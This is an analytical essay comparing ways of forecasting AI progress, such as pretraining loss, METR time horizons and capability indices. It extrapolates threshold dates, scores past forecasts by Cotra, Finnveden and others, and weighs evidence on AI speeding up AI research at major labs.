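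Choosing what to try seems to be one of those tasks. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote at OpenAI up to August. Researchers who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that the main idea came from a person but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Staff who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. One researcher felt they were better than the agents at judging ideas but had no confidence that this would last.

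AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a small test of that judgement. A team centred at Princeton asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers to write down their research questions. The team gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and six days. The researchers then reviewed the two results and rejected both.

The agents proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but soon dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half of their model-use budget. When their own automated reviews raised problems, they added caveats and carried on. Two papers are a very small sample, and reviewers who know that an AI wrote a paper may be biased against it, or may prefer the approach they took themselves. But time horizons would not have predicted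 these failures, because METR's suite consists mostly of tasks with a fixed goal. METR's own attempt to have models design evaluations, which Newsroom America reported in November, also produced nothing its staff could use.

Assessments of the overall speed-up differ widely between companies. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though parts of the work are becoming automated. METR put the speed-up at Anthropic at roughly twofold, based on evidence that Anthropic largely withheld. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of rapid self-improvement complains that the review leaves out too much. Cotra, who works at METR, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute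 much of Anthropic's acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs.

Google and Anthropic may have automated their research to different degrees. The two assessments also measured different things, since METR relied mainly on Anthropic's benchmark index, while Google assessed the research process as a whole. Both companies train models whose agents do well on long benchmark tasks, but a forecaster couldn't have predicted from those agents' time horizons alone a doubling at one company and no significant acceleration at the other.

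OpenAI's data allow a rough conversion from benchmark time horizons to real work in AI research. Models with a benchmark horizon of one working week have so far succeeded about half the time on tasks that take two or three hours inside the company, and progress with them has been perhaps a sixth faster than before. No other industry has published comparable data, and the conversion is unlikely to hold elsewhere. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a forecast for accountancy or law would need its own measurements.

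## The forecasts compared: support in data and connection to impact

The table compares eight cases, ending with OpenAI's workplace figures. For each case, it shows how the bridge variable is obtained, how that variable is connected to impact, and who could find a mistake.

| Case | Bridge variable | Input link | Impact link | Data | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | Pretraining loss | Scaling law, with projected spending, chips and algorithms | Length of text a judge needs, adjusted by a staff poll | Over 400 small training runs | Anyone can refit the law, but nobody has measured the judges |
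| Finnveden's forecast | Loss, then test scores | Scaling law, then a fitted curve | Judgement about what near-perfect scores allow | Eight GPT-3 models | Anyone who can train small models |
| OpenAI's loss series | Pretraining loss | Line through release dates | Abilities noticed afterwards | 13 models, 2022–2026 | OpenAI, and Microsoft with its permission |
| METR's time horizon | Task length | Line through release dates | Argument that a month of work is enough | Leading models since 2019 | METR, though outsiders can reanalyse its results |
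| Epoch Capabilities Index | Index score | Line through release dates | Conversion into METR's horizon | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Anyone, from public scores |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Task length | OpenAI's R&D compute | METR's month of work | 2018–2025 | Outsiders in part, because the compute figures are estimates |
| AI Futures Model | Task length, coding uplift and revenue | Effective compute | Thresholds chosen by judgement | METR's horizons, staff surveys, revenue | Anyone can rerun the model, but not the surveys |
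| OpenAI's agent success rates | Share of real tasks completed | Change since March 2026 | Measured, for one company | Eight months | OpenAI |

The success rates in the last row are the only measurements of the impact link, and they cover eight months at one company. In the other cases, forecasters argued for a threshold, chose one by judgement, used METR's threshold, or matched abilities to values after seeing the models. The amount of data supporting the input links varies more, from hundreds of experiments for the Direct Approach's scaling law to a handful of models for the steep part of OpenAI's loss trend.

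### Calculating a date

Once the forecaster has chosen a threshold, a simple extrapolation of any of these variables uses the same formula:

$$\text{time to threshold} = \frac{\text{threshold} - \text{present value}}{\text{yearly change}}$$

The formula assumes that the yearly change stays constant. Pretraining loss goes into it directly, but time horizons grow by doubling, so the forecaster counts them in doublings instead of hours. Going from 40 to 160 hours is two doublings, and a doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year.

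The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, in September 2026. The thresholds are METR's month of work and the one-year and three-year horizons that Kokotajlo has required for an automated coder. The growth rates are the latest reported rate and METR's original rate.

| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
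|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a month) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6,000 hours (three years) | 7.2 | 26 months | 51 months |

With the 16 hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in the spring as the starting value, the waits would range from 12 to 60 months. The newer starting value shortens them by about five months at the fast rate and about nine months at the slow rate.

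The answers in the table differ by up to 43 months. On average, the threshold accounts for about 27 of those months and the growth rate for 16. Raising the threshold from a month to three years adds 19 months at the fast rate and 36 at the slow one. Switching to the slow rate adds 7 months for the lowest threshold and 25 for the highest.

Kokotajlo's thresholds also refer to the 80% horizon. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is one fifth of its 50% horizon, reaching each threshold takes 2.3 more doublings, which adds 8 months at the fast rate and 16 at the slow one.

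For loss, the present value is 0.76 and the nearest threshold is 0.70, the upper edge of the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities. Cotra and Denain give two slopes, which lead to very different dates:

$$\frac{0.70-0.76}{-0.156} \approx 0.4 \text{ years} \qquad\qquad \frac{0.70-0.76}{-0.022} \approx 2.7 \text{ years}$$

Reaching 0.68, the lower edge, takes 6 months on the steep slope and 3.6 years on the shallow one. Across all four answers, the slope accounts for about 33 of the 39 months of difference and the threshold for the other 6.

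The starting value may be out of date here too. thezvi notes a further gap in OpenAI's chart between GPT-6.2 Astra and the company's next internal model. If 0.76 is GPT-6.2 Astra's loss, OpenAI is already partway to 0.70, and at the steep rate each 0.01 already gained shortens the remaining time by about three weeks.

The threshold seems to matter less for loss only because Pachocki's window is narrow, and he doesn't know what models will be able to do inside it. A threshold tied to a task is far less certain. The Direct Approach's middle case requires a loss 0.0055 above the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code is between 0.30 and 0.65, as the earlier illustration assumed, that threshold is between 0.31 and 0.66. Reaching it would then take 8 months to 3 years on the steep slope and 5 to 21 years on the shallow one. These estimates are probably too short, since loss falls more slowly as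 it nears its floor.

### How past forecasts have done

Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell how well calibrated the forecasters are. Time horizons allow a partial check. When METR published its first trends in March 2025, the strongest model it had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of about an hour. The table extends that horizon using the two doubling times METR reported in 2025, seven months for the period since 2019 and about 3.5 months for the period since 2024.

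| Model | Seven-month trend | 3.5-month trend | Measured or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 hours | 14 hours | About 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 6 hours | 38 hours | About 40 hours |

The faster trend, in which METR had little confidence at the time, came very close. The slower one was too low by a factor of four to seven, and its prediction for Opus 4.6 is below even METR's wide interval. But the success of one short series isn't a general reason to prefer recent data. METR's 89-day doubling time of January 2026, projected from o3, overshot GPT-6 Astra's horizon by more than a factor of two. The 40-hour figure is also a rounded number from the press, so the close match is partly luck.

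Forecasters who relied on the slower trend repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress. In April 2026, Lee assumed that task length would double every six or seven months and expected models to complete week-long tasks in 2027 and month-long ones in 2028. The Information reported that models were completing week-long tasks before the end of 2026.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast is more useful for scoring because she gave a range. On 14 January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at 15 and 40 hours.

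Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published on 5 March, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would fail half of 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if it could still be measured.

GPT-6 Astra reached Cotra's 80th percentile with almost four months of the year left. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading model will have a horizon of about 85 hours at the end of December, twice that percentile and somewhat short of her revised guess. One result in five should land above a well-calibrated forecaster's 80th percentile, so one miss is weak evidence about her calibration. But it does show how much weight she still gave the long-run trend in January, even though she suspected it was out of date.

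Cotra revised her forecast even though the new evidence looked weak. The interval for Opus 4.6 began at 5 hours, which was compatible with no improvement on Opus 4.5. She didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, and relied more on how many of the longest tasks Opus 4.6 could solve and on reports of agents building a browser and a compiler. A forecaster who had waited for a statistically clear change in the trend would have kept the worse forecast.

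Not every error was in the same direction. The AI 2027 scenario, for example, expected faster progress than has occurred.

Forecasts that use loss are harder to score. The Direct Approach predicts only the date of transformative AI, so its accuracy cannot be checked in 2026. Finnveden's 2020 forecast does allow a rough check. He thought near-perfect scores on the benchmarks of the time would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, at a cost of about $1 billion, and quite possibly a hundred times more compute than that. According to OpenAI's Pachocki, models had largely saturated those benchmarks around GPT-4. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and the largest runs of 2023 used only 30 to 80 times as many. Such a run cost an estimated $61 million, according to Epoch AI's model.

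Better algorithms accounted for some of the difference, and Finnveden had allowed for them, but his estimate was still too cautious. He overestimated the impact, however. He judged that a model with such scores could automate customer service and routine assistant work, but GPT-4 did not automate either when it came out.

### What the measures disagree about

Forecasters could ignore the choice of bridge variable if all the candidates moved together. They have diverged twice since 2023.

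| Measure | GPT-4 to the end of 2025 | Pace in 2026 compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Almost flat | About 7 times as fast |
| METR's 50% horizon | From 3.5 minutes to about 6 hours | About 1.2 times as fast |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 24 points by GPT-5 | About the same |
| Anthropic's internal index | – | 1.9 times as fast, since October 2025 |

The figure of 1.2 is the ratio of METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 to the 3.6 months reported for its new suite, so the change of tasks may account for some of the difference.

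GPT-5.2 predicts OpenAI's code only slightly better than GPT-4 does, yet its time horizon is about a hundred times as long. Epoch AI gives a plausible reason for the small gain in prediction. OpenAI needed a new flagship quickly, because Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Post-training takes a lot of testing and specially made data, especially for a large model. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI therefore put as much post-training as it could into a smaller model and left the larger GPT-4.5 behind. That decision kept loss nearly flat for years while abilities grew, and a scaling law can't predict such decisions.

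Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress pretraining loss misses in general. He used open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can measure their base models' loss. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise over time 52% as fast as the best open-weight score does (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result hardly changes whether he measures loss on code, web text or other pretraining data, which partly answers the worry about OpenAI's choice of text.

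Tracking loss therefore misses about half of the progress in these models. OpenAI's record roughly fits this. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, its index score rose about 10 points a year, two thirds of the frontier's recent rate, while its loss stayed almost flat. Ivanov isn't sure that his result carries over to closed models. He also concludes that an agreement among companies to cap loss could at most halve the speed of progress. If companies then put all their effort into later training, the share of progress that loss misses could change too.

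In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Loss fell much faster than before, while the public index kept its old pace. GPT-6 Astra came out seven months after the loss trend bent, and its index score is still close to the old line. Later models with still lower losses may change this, but so far a sevenfold change in the slope of loss hasn't visibly changed the slope of the index. This counts against converting one directly into the other.

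Anthropic's doubled pace is harder to reconcile with the steady public index. nostalgebraist points out that each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI sped up in 2024, overtook its rivals and set the pace of the frontier. Anthropic sped up in the same way only in late 2025, and caught up. If the frontier had sped up twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

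METR, which attributed perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance, saw internal evidence that outsiders can't examine. If the speed-up came from a late gain from reinforcement learning, Anthropic's index should keep rising at its new, steady rate in 2027, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas if it came from AI assistance that improves with each model, the index should rise faster and faster.

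The choice of models also affects the estimate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's index several ways, including with only public models and with only the Opus family. In dprkay's reading, the data fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had rejected the idea of a jump alone. A jump plus a moderate change in slope would still bring forward the date of reaching any threshold near the present level, but it would shorten long forecasts less than a 1.9-fold change in slope would.

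The horizon and the index also diverged in the spring. When METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview caused alarm, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model wasn't far off trend on the broader index. He thinks much of the recent gain came from software around the model, such as code interpreters and automatic checks. These help most with programming, which makes up most of METR's tasks. If he is right, both measures can be accurate, and the index is the better guide to the effect on office work in general.

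Growth in both the horizon and the index sped up in 2024, but by different amounts. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of the index rose by 90% in April 2024 and that of METR's horizon by 40% in October. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI got the best fit with separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can score, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

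### A fixed scale without an agreed meaning

Loss has a better scale than measured capability because a loss of 0.80 on a fixed text means the same thing in any year. Researchers can measure it without writing harder questions or timing human experts, and a developer can forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it.

Loss may also give the earliest sign that AI is speeding up AI research. In a summary quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's Boaz Barak describes how this could happen: clever ideas lower the loss, and models with a lower loss are better at finding clever ideas. Such a cycle would appear in a base model's loss as soon as pretraining ended, in benchmark scores only after further training and testing, and in economic statistics much later.

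But a loss of 0.70 has no agreed meaning outside AI research, and Ivanov's result suggests that the jobs a model with that loss could do would change from year to year. Loss is therefore most useful to a developer who knows what its own later training adds.

### A familiar unit and a suite that runs out

A manager or a minister can understand what task length means. Measuring task length also let METR combine three benchmarks of very different difficulty and compare GPT-2 with models released six years later, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains.

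The same article warns that people can read too much into the unit because it is familiar. Many readers took METR's 2025 trend to mean that AI could replace most workers within five years, though the tasks were much tidier than real work. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, tasks from its two main benchmarks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Second Thoughts adds that AI may improve at different rates on different kinds of work, just as the price of wind turbines has fallen more slowly than the price of transistors. In that case, a single doubling time wouldn't apply to the whole economy.

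The horizon also has a practical weakness, because METR's suite keeps running out of hard tasks. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 8 or 20 hours. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task costs at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part. Kinniment and colleagues have since added longer tasks, but they write in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure.

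Marcus suggests that requiring more than 50% success would be an easier way to extend the suite's life. Models that pass half of the long tasks may still fall short of 80% or 95%. Higher success rates are also more relevant to employers. But METR found in its own sensitivity tests that its 80% horizons depend much more on the shape of the fitted curve than its 50% horizons do.

Cotra doubts that the unit means the same thing at the lengths forecasters care about. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the ones before it. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, is somewhat easier to divide. A month's work usually splits into parts that different people can do at the same time, and a project that takes years nearly always does. Such a project may be a bundle of shorter tasks, and an AI that can reliably do those tasks could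 then do the whole project. Some copies would divide up the work and keep records, and the rest would carry it out.

If Cotra is right, forecasters who require a horizon of a year or three years are setting the bar higher than necessary. She gives 80 hours as an example of a sufficient length. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours, so if agents had to succeed at 80% of 80-hour tasks, the horizon would have to double 3.3 times. That would take one year at the fast rate and two at the slow rate. Reaching an 80% horizon of 6,000 hours would take about 3 years at the fast rate and 5.5 at the slow rate.

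Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might itself be a two-month task. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large human team would need. Projects that split easily would then not count as harder than they are, but METR would have to time teams as well as individuals.

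Forecasters can also watch for events in real work that don't depend on METR's suite. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use several imperfect indicators together and to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. They suggest reconsidering if AI systems complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Neither trigger could be stated as a value of pretraining loss.

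Cotra's examples suggest that agents had already met the first condition by March 2026, at least for software with a very precise specification. The second condition is harder to check. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate on one group of short tasks, not the share of its research that AI does.
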